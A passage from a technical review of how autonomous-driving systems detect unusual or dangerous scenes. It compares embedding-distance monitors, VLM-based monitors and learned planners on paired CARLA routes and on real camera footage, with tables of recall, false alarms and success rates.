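distance = 1 − similarity to the nearest stored scene.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances from each stored scene to its nearest neighbour. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the two stored scenes above are the nearest to the two new scenes below.

| New scene | Embedding | Nearest stored scene | Similarity | Distance | Result |
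|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrying traffic lights | (12, 5) | Crossroads | 63/65 = 0.97 | 0.03 | Passed as normal |
| Harmless road lined with palm trees | (0, 1) | Suburban street | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.20 | Flagged |

The monitor misses the truck because its scene is close to the stored crossroads, which also contains traffic lights. It raises a false alarm at the palm trees because nothing in the store looks like them. Adding a palm-lined road to the store would remove the false alarm. Adding more crossroads can't move the truck further from the normal scenes, but it might lower the threshold, because normal scenes lie closer to their neighbours in a denser store. If the threshold fell to 0.02, the monitor would flag the truck.

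The store's variety matters more than its size, so recording the same commute many times would add little. When Sinha and colleagues tested the method on written scene descriptions, accuracy improved steadily as the store covered more kinds of object, while extra examples brought diminishing gains.

In CARLA, the researchers tried text and image embeddings. The text version embeds a list of detected objects with Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The image version uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Both used the 95th-percentile threshold and compared each scene with the five nearest stored scenes instead of one. At first, the store included normal frames from the routes where the anomalies appeared. The researchers then removed those routes from the store to simulate driving somewhere new.

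| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, familiar routes | 95% | 5% |
| Text embeddings, unseen routes | 96% | 19% |
| Image embeddings, familiar routes | 86% | 5% |
| Image embeddings, unseen routes | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V reasoning about the image | 89% | 10% |

On unseen routes, CLIP flagged more than half of the harmless frames. It also caught more anomalies than before, presumably because almost everything on those routes looked new. Sinha and colleagues explain that CLIP embeddings mix visual features with semantic ones, so a street's embedding can be far from those in the store just because the street looks different.

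The threshold formula may have contributed. It leaves out only the stored frame being scored. If the frames just before and after that one remain in the store, its nearest neighbour is almost identical and the threshold comes out very low. Frames from a new street have no such neighbours, so their scores would easily exceed it.

The text version's false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled on unseen routes, although the paper describes this version as unaffected by visual appearance. A new route can bring new combinations of objects as well as new scenery. The text results also depended on corrections that wouldn't be available in a car. The researchers deleted false detections from the detector's lists and added anomalies it had missed. With the uncorrected lists, Mistral's average accuracy was at best 70%, compared with 94% after correction. The paper presents the corrected version as a proof of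 concept for a car with a reliable detector.

### New or dangerous

A distance can't show whether a new scene is dangerous, so Sinha and colleagues use it only to decide when to call a slower language model, which reasons about the scene and decides whether the vehicle should carry on or take a fallback action. In their test on written descriptions of air taxi scenes, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

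The CARLA experiments included no equivalent test for cars, because every anomaly there called for action. The CARLA scores therefore measure how well the monitors separated those anomalies from ordinary scenes, but not whether they could tell a dangerous novelty from a harmless one. The 57% false-alarm rate is the best indication of what happens when harmless novelty is common.

The slower model, GPT-4, took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason about a scene. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 260 metres in that time. The planner allows for the delay by keeping several fallback routes open until the answer arrives. In 500 simulated drone flights with a dangerous anomaly, the drone always reached the fallback area that the language model chose, whereas a planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23%. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. A car that had to keep fallback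 routes open for 19 seconds might need to slow down a lot, and on an unfamiliar route it could have to do so every few seconds.

### Comparing patches and objects

A single embedding for a whole image can hide a small anomaly among ordinary surroundings. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares smaller parts of the image with stored embeddings from normal driving. One version uses DINOv2 to embed 256 square patches. The other finds the outline of each object and averages the embeddings of the patches inside it. Both can locate the anomaly, and a filter removes small isolated detections. To set the threshold, the researchers compared each frame only with frames from other drives, which avoids matches with near-identical neighbours.

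The next table gives the share of anomalous frames caught, followed by the false-alarm rate. The patch and object results include the filter.

| Scenes | GPT-4o | Patches | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30%, 6% | 37%, 38% | 54%, 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12%, 3% | 4%, 33% | 17%, 11% |
| Strange object | 62%, 8% | 57%, 33% | 37%, 18% |
| All | 33%, 3% | 36%, 36% | 44%, 17% |

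Ronecker and colleagues describe the object version as comparable to GPT-4o, which judged the images directly. The comparison is based on the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The object version scored 0.51 and GPT-4o scored 0.47. But the object version raised false alarms more than five times as often, and about six in ten of its alarms were correct, compared with more than eight in ten for GPT-4o.

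An F1 score of 0.51 is also easy to reach on this test. The published rates imply that about 36% of the frames contained an anomaly, so flagging every frame would score about 0.53. The patch version flagged normal and anomalous frames at the same rate, so it did no better than chance overall. The object version did better than chance, mainly on the truck.

The patch version may have done well on these scenes partly because of the simulator. The truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, a model missing from the normal drives, and the patch version sometimes flagged the truck but not the traffic lights on it. A monitor that reacts only to the unfamiliar vehicle could do well on these scenes but would miss the same lights on an ordinary lorry. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the patch version responds mainly to visual novelty. Its false alarms often came from vegetation or unusual buildings.

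GPT-4o scored 33%, while a much older language model scored 92% on the same kinds of scene. The scoring method probably explains much of the gap, because Ronecker and colleagues scored each frame separately instead of scoring each appearance as a whole. But GPT-4o also made real mistakes. It called the stop sign on a billboard a useful safety reminder, and in one scene it flagged the truck as badly aligned but did not object to the traffic lights it was carrying. A test that records only "normal" or "anomaly" counts the truck answer as correct.

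Later work has relied more on VLMs and moved from CARLA to photographs. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that structured reasoning raises VLMs' recall on real driving images. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts a VLM with a detector trained on undamaged surfaces, using images of damaged roads. The detector produced an unlabelled heat map of the unusual areas, while the VLM gave a classification that a car could act on. The paper warns against ranking them by their scores, because they do different jobs.

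### Planning around named dangers

After a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle needs a safe place to go. In the system by Sinha and colleagues, engineers specify these fallback areas in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that finds fallback areas itself and plans a route around semantic dangers.

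FORTRESS does its slow computation before anything goes wrong. A VLM marks places in the camera image that match a general description, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car. A language model lists possible dangers in short phrases, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". The system embeds each phrase and measures how close descriptions of known safe scenes are to it. A new description counts as unsafe if it is closer to the phrase than nearly all of the safe descriptions. When an alarm comes, the planner looks for a path to one of the marked places, keeping the highest danger score along the path as low as possible.

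FORTRESS partly solves the problem of harmless novelty. A palm-lined road may be far from every stored scene, but it is probably also far from the danger phrase "Near Human", so FORTRESS would let the car use it. However, a person or language model must already have named the danger. False alarms can also add up. If ten phrases each wrongly flag 1% of safe descriptions, together they could flag up to 10%.

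The best version caught 83% of the unsafe written driving scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, asked directly whether each scene was safe, caught every unsafe scene but also flagged 77% of the safe ones. The embedding model that did best on driving had a balanced accuracy of 90% there but only 66% on data from a real walking robot, where a different model reached 90%. A developer can set the thresholds without examples of hazards, but would need some to choose the right embedding model.

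Ganai and colleagues also used CARLA, but tested a drone instead of a car. The drone had to land on a roof that had no people, fire engines or traffic cones on it. Their system, FORTRESS, found a safe plan more than 90% of the time, and in the remaining cases every roof was occupied. On drone hardware, checking a location took 0.011 seconds. Planning a path took 1.28 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 18 metres in that time. They leave manoeuvres such as merging into moving traffic to future work, because the danger zones have a fixed radius and the chosen destinations don't move.

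### Compared with a trained classifier

The methods need different information in advance, and that largely determines the mistakes they make.

| System | What it must have seen | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Labelled safe and unsafe scenes for each rule | A violation that resembles its safe training scenes | A safe scene that shares a cue with violations |
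| Distance monitor | Varied normal driving | A hazard made of familiar parts | Unfamiliar scenery, buildings or vehicles |
| Language model reading an object list | No driving footage, only examples in the prompt | A hazard missing from the list, or one that seems normal in words | An object that the detector misdescribes |
| FORTRESS | Safe descriptions and a list of named dangers | A danger that nobody named | A safe scene described in words close to a danger |

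A distance monitor is also weak on the school-bus rule because a bus with its arm out can look much the same whether the car is braking or about to drive past. The monitor will probably pass both scenes or flag both, depending on whether its store includes stopped buses. A classifier can learn the difference if its latent state includes the car's motion and its labels record violations.

The published scores don't show which approach works better. Cheng and colleagues didn't use an anomaly monitor as a baseline, and the monitor tests in CARLA had no scenes for the school-bus, ambulance or roadworks rules. A fairly easy way to compare the approaches would be to run a distance monitor, with a store built only from ordinary driving, on LSRE's clips.

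A car could also use both. If the store held the classifier's own training scenes, a large distance would be a sign that the margin score might be unreliable. In the earlier two-feature example, the white bus that the classifier wrongly passed was 0.55 from the yellow one, far above a threshold of 0.05. The car could then slow down instead of relying on the classifier, but it would also slow down for the palm trees.

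## Paired simulator routes that change one thing at a time

When Sinha and colleagues ran their image monitor on unseen routes, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%. The streets, buildings and objects had all changed, so we can't tell which of them caused the false alarms. A paired test avoids this problem by running the same system on two versions of one route. The road, starting point, destination and traffic stay the same, and only one planned detail changes, such as a deer crossing instead of a pedestrian. If the car stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, the street is unlikely to explain the difference.

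Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of this kind in CARLA. The changed routes contain 17 kinds of scene that the standard simulator lacks. Routes average 219 metres, short enough for each to test a single event. They tested seven learned planners, not classifiers, and ran each with three random seeds. On average, the planners succeeded on 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the changed ones. The paper's headline 22.8% drop in success rate is the average of each planner's fall relative to its own score on the familiar routes.

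A hand-written driver with access to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so almost all of them can be completed. The researchers had extended this driver to handle the new scenes, so its score doesn't measure how well hand-written rules generalise.

### Scores by type of change

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. If a car finishes the route but a collision multiplies its score by 0.6, it scores 60. The success rate is stricter, because one collision makes the whole route a failure. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two:

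harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate).

For example, the planner SimLingo had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3% on familiar routes, which gives a harmonic mean of 80.9. On changed routes, its driving score was 71.7 and its success rate was 55.0%, so the harmonic mean fell by 23.1% to 62.2. The harmonic mean is 0 whenever the success rate is 0, even if the car completed most of every route.

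The next table covers the four planners that scored above 70 on familiar routes. HiP-AD uses six cameras, and SimLingo uses one camera and a VLM. TransFuser++ combines camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. PlanT 2.0 has no sensors and receives the true positions of objects from the simulator.

| Type of change | Example of a familiar route | Its changed version | Average fall in harmonic mean |
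|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Clear road | An obstacle blocks the whole road for 60 seconds | 53.6% |
| Sideways avoidance | Standard roadworks | The same roadworks without the warning sign | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | A pedestrian crosses | An animal crosses | 7.2% |
| Nothing to react to | Clear road | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4.4% |

The last figure is the average of the four planners' published changes, one of which was a small improvement. Relative changes mean little for the weaker planners. For example, UniAD's score for sideways avoidance rose by 84%, but only to 13.0.

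The largest fall is the hardest to interpret. In three of the four kinds of behaviour scene, the familiar route contains no hazard. The pair therefore compares driving along a clear road with stopping and waiting, and a planner could lose points just because waiting is a harder task. These pairs show that the planners lack a response, but they don't measure how much a new appearance lowers the score of a planner that already has it. The slowing and stopping pairs do measure this, since the right response is the same in both versions.

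Repeated runs matter even with a paired design. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scene five times with the same seed and got a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2 each time. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. A 20-point difference between two single runs could therefore be chance.

### A new appearance with a familiar response

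Gerstenecker and colleagues altered stop signs in five ways, for example by covering part of the sign with snow or stickers. Three of the four planners drove as before. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign violations on 33% of routes, up from 6%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counted as a violation. A classifier that recognised stop signs as well as SimLingo might therefore have been no less accurate on the altered signs.

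Results for animals were more uneven. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, which also report the objects they detect, were more likely to react correctly to animals with a somewhat human shape, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian when its legs were clearly visible, and it placed the pedestrian's outline around the legs. The models seem to generalise from pedestrians to animals that resemble them, but not to living things on the road in general. The paper doesn't give a success rate for each animal, so the size of the effect is unknown.

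Another pair of routes tests priority at junctions. In CARLA's standard scenario, an emergency vehicle crosses in front of the planner's car, which has right of way. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and PlanT had noticeably more collisions, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles cross out of turn. This is clearly a failure for a planner. But a classifier for the ambulance rule could correctly ignore the ordinary car and leave the danger to a collision check, because that rule depends on the vehicle being an ambulance.

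### Missing cones and warning signs

The roadworks pairs give the clearest evidence of shortcuts. TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33.15 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT's fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing but the large warning sign remained. PlanT receives true object positions, so poor vision cannot explain its failure. It had apparently learned to go round cones rather than whatever blocks the lane.

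PlanT also made the opposite mistake. It swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because a small object in that position resembles a cone at the edge of roadworks. Together, the two errors make it much more likely that PlanT learned a shortcut than either would alone. The extra evidence is useful because the roadworks scores probably come from very few routes. The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of scene, an average of about six pairs each, and the roadworks pairs include several different alterations.

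TransFuser++ and PlanT depended on different objects, so training examples that fixed one model's failures might do little for the other's. SimLingo's score dropped less when the sign was removed, from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues take this to suggest that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the lidar pattern of CARLA's standard roadworks.

All four planners also did badly when unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, with harmonic means between 11 and 23. The objects were large and easy to see, and many came from the same source as CARLA's own objects, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to be the main cause. But these planners have difficulty going round obstacles even on the familiar routes, where their scores for sideways avoidance were only about 56 to 68, based on the published figures.

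Bulat and colleagues varied the object in the road while keeping it easy to pass. They put fourteen different objects, including a doghouse, a trampoline and a cardboard box, half a metre into the lane, with about eight metres of road left free. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed every object in every run. TFv6, a newer planner from the same family as TransFuser++, would not pass the vending machine or the plastic chair in two of three runs with each. Strange objects alone therefore don't stop most of these planners from driving correctly. The test is weaker evidence about objects that block the lane, because passing these fourteen took a small correction at most.

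Familiar cues in harmless places caused less trouble, but the scores may understate the problem. PlanT and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on the changed routes where they had nothing to react to, and in the scoring that *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes for this benchmark, driving too slowly doesn't make a route a failure. A classifier would be penalised for each false alarm it raised in the same places.

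### Roads that require waiting

In one group of pairs, a wall, usually printed with a full-size picture of a road, blocks the road for 60 seconds. The harmonic mean fell from around 100 to 0 for all four planners. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road instead, PlanT lost 69.5% and TransFuser++ lost 26.7%. In one published example, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed. A classifier trained on the same scenes might have flagged the danger, since it doesn't have to plan how to wait.

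SimLingo also did badly when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. Its harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of cases. It did slow down, but its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, so it seems to have failed to recognise the pedestrians.

A planner that stops correctly can also get a lower driving score than one that doesn't. Bulat and colleagues gradually moved two parked cars together until they blocked the road. When the gap was too narrow to pass, SimLingo never stopped and had an average driving score of 52.2, while the planners that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Fail2Drive partly avoids this problem, because its obstacles disappear after a minute and its success rate counts a collision as a failure.

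### VLM pretraining and later results

SimLingo uses a broadly pretrained VLM, but its 23.1% fall was larger than those of TransFuser++ (16.5%) and HiP-AD (15.1%), which have no VLM. Pretraining clearly wasn't enough for transfer, but it may still have helped. The benchmark can't isolate its effect because the planners also differ in sensors, design and training data, and there is no version of SimLingo without pretraining.

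SimLingo normally writes a short text about the scene before it acts. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this text affects its driving. On a standard CARLA benchmark, writing the text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. BLUE adds a small network that decides, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write the text or act directly.

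The next table gives success rates for BLUE and other planners tested on the same pairs. AutoAgent0 is a layer of checks around an existing planner.

| System | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
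| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.5% |

Newer planners score much higher on changed routes, but mostly because they drive better everywhere. BridgeDrive's success rate on changed routes is 14 points higher than TransFuser++'s, but its relative drop is almost the same. BLUE scores four points higher than SimLingo on changed routes, which is too small a difference to interpret. With 100 routes, the 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly 10 points either side, even if the two planners' results were moderately correlated from route to route.

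More training can improve driving in new scenes without including examples of them. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive on public CARLA training routes, collected corrections from an expert program around its failures, and trained it further on those corrections. SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 55% to 66%. The extra training gave it practice at avoiding and recovering from near-collisions, which were scarce in its original data, so the gain may come from better control as well as better recognition.

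AutoAgent0 narrowed the gap most. A separate detector and a VLM describe the scene, fixed rules reject unsafe plans, and the VLM then chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round an obstacle. Parts of the detector were also trained on about 4,350 labelled CARLA frames, and the driving tests don't separate the effect of this training from that of the rest of the system. In tests with the SparseDriveV2 planner, replacing the detector's output with true object positions raised average success across both kinds of route from 83.4% to 90.3%, so recognition errors still accounted for some of the failures.

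### Monitors on the same pairs

*AutoAgent0* also includes a comparison of several monitors on 80 of the pairs, all attached to SparseDriveV2, with one run per route.

| System | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| With an uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| With an adaptation of Sinha and colleagues' system | 52.5% | 45.0% |
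| With AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% |

The uncertainty monitor slows the car when no plan scores clearly higher than the others. Both this monitor and the adapted system, which looks for unusual scenes, made the planner less successful even on familiar routes. The paper suggests that the adapted system intervened too often, which fits the high false-alarm rates of distance monitors on new streets.

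But a correct alarm can also lower the success rate if the car brakes and never starts moving again. In a related test on all the routes, rules that rejected unsafe plans without offering an alternative cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. These results therefore can't be converted into recall or false-alarm rates.

### Using the pairs for a classifier

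To test a classifier directly, a developer would replace the planner with a scripted driver that follows the same path at the same speed in both versions of a route. If a planner drove instead and reacted to the change, the images would soon differ for other reasons. Some of the scripted drives must break the rule so that the classifier has violations to detect. Fail2Drive's tools already let users remove or replace roadworks objects without editing the simulator's code, but school-bus pairs would need new scenes.

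In some pairs the correct label stays the same, for example when a white school bus replaces a yellow one and the car drives past the extended arm of each. Suppose a classifier catches both violations in 78 of 100 pairs, only the familiar one in 12, only the changed one in 2, and neither in 8. Its recall falls from 90% to 80%. If b is the number of pairs where it catches only the familiar violation, c the number where it catches only the changed one, and n the total, the standard error of the fall is

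√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(14 − 1) / 100 = 3.6 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. It would extend about 10 points if the same recall came from two unrelated sets of 100 clips.

In other pairs the correct label changes, as when the car passes a school bus with its stop arm out in one clip and folded in the other. The useful score for these pairs is the share in which the classifier labels both clips correctly. A classifier that raises an alarm at every bus would label half of the clips correctly but get no pair right. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

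A developer could change the cue in small steps instead of testing only two versions. Bulat and colleagues did this with the gap between the parked cars, and TFv6 switched from stopping to driving on at a gap of about 2.8 metres. For the school bus, the developer could swing the stop arm out a few degrees at a time and record the angle at which the alarm comes on. Repeating the test with a white bus would show whether the alarm comes on at the same angle, later, or not at all.

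## Tests on real camera footage

In CARLA, a tester can extend a school bus's stop arm at will, and the simulator provides the correct label. With real footage, testers have to use or edit the scenes a camera recorded, and someone has to decide what each scene means. This makes the labels less certain, but the images contain the glare, clutter and awkward viewpoints that a classifier would have to handle on the road.

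### A monitor that describes the scene first

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* presents SAVANT, a procedure for getting better answers from an existing VLM. Like the monitors tested in CARLA, it looks for semantic anomalies. SAVANT prompts the VLM for four separate descriptions of the image, covering the road, the signs and signals, the road users, and the weather and light. It then shows the VLM the image again with these descriptions and asks whether the scene contains a semantic anomaly, so each image takes five queries.

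The images come from CODA, a set of 9,640 real road pictures with unusual contents. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google VLM, drafted a description and a verdict for each image, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of the drafts. The researchers set aside 1,020 of these as a test set, half anomalous and half normal, and used the rest to train a small open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because the halves are equal, the false-alarm rate in the last column of this table can be calculated as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

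| VLM and method | Queries | Recall | Accuracy | Calculated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, plain yes-or-no question | 1 | 62% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemini, free description first | 2 | 66% | 77% | 12% |
| Gemini, all four topics in one question | 1 | 94% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini, SAVANT | 5 | 90% | 85% | 20% |
| Gemini, SAVANT with tuned prompts | 5 | 90% | 88% | 14% |
| Qwen, plain question, before training | 1 | 48% | 55% | 39% |
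| Qwen, plain question, after training | 1 | 91% | 94% | 3% |

The third row has the highest recall, but mostly because Gemini flagged far more images of every kind. SAVANT with tuned prompts is a real improvement over the plain question because recall rose by 28 points and the false-alarm rate fell slightly.

The trained Qwen model is the closest counterpart to LSRE on real images, because it is also a small, fast model trained on labels that a VLM drafted. It answered in 0.08 seconds, compared with 17.8 seconds for Gemini using the whole procedure. Some of its gain may come from learning what the labellers counted as "anomalous". Whether a badly parked van qualifies is partly a convention, which a model would learn from about 4,000 images labelled in the same way. The bigger VLMs in the paper's comparison were not trained on these labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85% accuracy with only the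 yes-or-no question. The labels may also lean towards Gemini's answers, since people correcting a draft tend to leave borderline answers unchanged.

The test images come from the same collection as the training images, and the researchers held back no type of anomaly from training. The 91% recall therefore applies to new pictures of familiar types. The researchers could test transfer to unfamiliar types with their existing data, because their labels record which of the four topics each anomaly involves. For example, 39.7% of anomalies involve signs, signals or barriers. Training without these anomalies and testing only on them would show whether the model had learned a general idea of a misleading scene.

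### Other cities and smaller hazards

Another way to test generalisation is to hold out a whole dataset. *UniDrive* (2026) did this with a VLM system that explains driving risks, testing it without further training on two large public datasets, nuScenes and BDD100K. On nuScenes, the system led by 9.1% on questions that required reasoning about the situation. A new dataset changes the camera, the city and the weather at once, but it may contain much the same kinds of scene as the training data. Most of its images probably belong at step 2 of the five-step scale in the opening section.

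General-purpose VLMs seem better at identifying the broad type of hazard than the details. *DriveSafe* (Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2026) found that without extra training, these models did worse than specialised methods at identifying which object was dangerous and where it was. Fine-tuning a small add-on network on descriptions paired with risks put the paper's own system ahead of both. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested three open VLMs on road scenes from Bangladesh and found them weak at anticipating latent risks, the kind the school-bus rule guards against.

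Distance makes the task harder. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes COOOL, a set of dashcam videos of hazards outside the usual object categories. Many of the hazards cover less than 50 × 50 pixels, or are hard to make out, when the driver begins to react. The SAVANT researchers shrank every image to 360 pixels in height because larger images brought little benefit on CODA. In a 1,080-pixel-tall frame, this would shrink a 50-pixel hazard to about 17 pixels, which might remove the detail needed to recognise a distant stop arm.

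### Flashing lights and roadworks

The flashing lights that trigger a driving system's rule for ambulances can also make the ambulance harder to detect. *PaniCar* (2025) shows this in images from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, where an object detector's confidence in a vehicle dropped from 0.98 to 0.03 when the vehicle's emergency lights came on. The effect is mainly a problem in the dark, and tests in a simulator that draws flashing lights without lens glare could easily miss it.

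Roadworks have attracted more research, perhaps because they break many assumptions at once. *WorkIng* (2026) points out that temporary, local rules replace the usual ones, and that signs and the colours of temporary lane markings differ between regions. Real examples are scarce. Only about one in 30 training samples in *WZPlanner* (2026) is real (5,178 real and 149,478 synthetic). *WorkIng* has more than 12,000 annotated frames, but they come from 32 kilometres of driving, and neighbouring frames will often show the same cones.

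Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested six VLM-based planners on ROADWork, a dataset of real drives through roadworks. They counted a plan as a failure if it was more than 50 pixels from the recorded path on average and more than 100 pixels away at the end. Mainstream VLMs failed in 68.0% of cases. They counted a scenario as a failure if more than half of its cases failed. Scenario failure rates ranged from 70% for GPT-4o to 82% for SimLingo, the planner from the paired CARLA tests. Pixel distance is a crude measure, because a plan could differ from the human driver's path and still stay within the cones.

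In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures occur because VLMs base their reasoning on more familiar things, such as the permanent lane markings, although they can detect cones and barriers. They trained a model to write out how the roadworks should affect its path. This reduced the average path error on ROADWork by 9.0%, and rewarding the model for consistency between text and path reduced it by a further 3.0%. If the whole problem were that models fail to connect the roadworks to their path, one might expect a larger improvement.

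### Pasting an obstacle into a real scene

These tests all compare different scenes. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) instead applied Fail2Drive's paired design to real images. They pasted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded drives, at the point the recording car's front bumper had reached 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. The object and its shadow appear in the earlier frames and in up to four camera views, and all other pixels stay the same. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a standard driving benchmark, and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA, with the recording car travelling at 5 to 40 kilometres an hour.

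They tested six planners. Four are vision-language-action models, which extend a VLM so that it outputs a path for the next few seconds, and two extend a video-generating model in a similar way. A plan gets a safety score P of 1 if it causes no collision for which the car is at fault and stays on the drivable part of the road, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's dataset has no map, so only collisions count there. The main measure is

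ΔP = P of the plan for the edited scene − P of the plan for the original scene,

averaged over all scenes, with both plans scored as if the obstacle were there. Subtracting the second term removes lucky escapes. For example, NVIDIA's planner Alpamayo 1.5 had safe plans in 38.0% of scenes with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. When it planned without seeing the pedestrian, 2.3% of its plans would have been safe anyway, so ΔP is 35.7 points.

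The next table gives ΔP in percentage points for obstacles two seconds ahead, the easiest setting for most of the planners.

| Planner and dataset | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
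| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |

A planner can react and still collide, so Theodoridis and colleagues measured how much each planner reduced the speed at contact. Alpamayo 1.5 reduced it by up to 10 kilometres an hour, and the four planners at the bottom of the table by less than 2. A third measure is the share of scenes in which the plan hardly changed. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans moved by an average of less than five centimetres.

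The braking required was often moderate. A car that would reach an obstacle in τ seconds at a constant speed v is vτ away from it, and stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ). At 40 kilometres an hour with two seconds to go, that is 2.8 metres per second squared, well below the limit of 8 that the researchers assume for a dry road. With half a second to go, some collisions were unavoidable, but leaving them out changed ΔP by at most 0.2 points.

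The pasted objects aren't fully realistic, so the planners might have ignored them as image faults. Two checks make this unlikely. In the first, an ordinary object detector found the object in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The second used 308 unedited images with a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead, and changed only the speed and past movement reported to the planner, so that its car seemed to be approaching the vehicle too fast. At 1.5 seconds before a collision, gentle to moderate braking would have been enough, but at most 1% of the plans from ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM were safe.

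Standard training may weaken the reaction. ReCogDrive was trained in three stages, and its score on the ordinary NAVSIM test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. Meanwhile, its ΔP for a stationary car at driving speeds below 20 kilometres an hour fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first two versions also differ in the part that produces the path, so the training data may not explain all of the fall from 10.4 to 4.9.

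### Braking lessons and harmless decoys

Theodoridis and colleagues then trained ReCogDrive to brake, starting from the version from its second training stage. They pasted obstacles into 1,957 scenes from separate training drives and constructed a correct plan for each. Each plan followed the recorded path but slowed steadily to stop one metre short of the obstacle, or braked at the maximum rate if there wasn't room. Training changed only the action head, the part that turns the VLM's internal state into a path.

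A planner trained only on these scenes could learn to brake whenever it detected a pasted object. To prevent this, the researchers added an equal number of decoys, which placed the same pedestrian or car in the same street but four metres to the side, always at least a metre clear of the path of the car being driven. The correct plan for each decoy was what the human driver had done. Unedited scenes made up the remaining third of the training data.

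ReCogDrive could have taken another shortcut by using the object's orientation as well as its position. The car in the path faces the same way as the planner's car, but the decoy car faces the opposite way. The dangerous walker crosses the road, while the decoy walker moves parallel to it. Only the standing pedestrian looks the same in both versions.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
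| Trained object types, new scenes | ΔP | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Standing animals | ΔP | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles, altered speed | P | 6.8% | 54.2% |

About two-thirds of the gain transferred to animals (a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep), which had no counterpart in the extra training. However, the test included no animals beside the path, only in it. The best evidence that ReCogDrive hadn't just started shortening its plans in every scene comes from the original, unedited scenes, where it shortened its plan by 20% or more in only 0.9% of cases. Its ordinary NAVSIM score fell by just 0.2, to 86.0.

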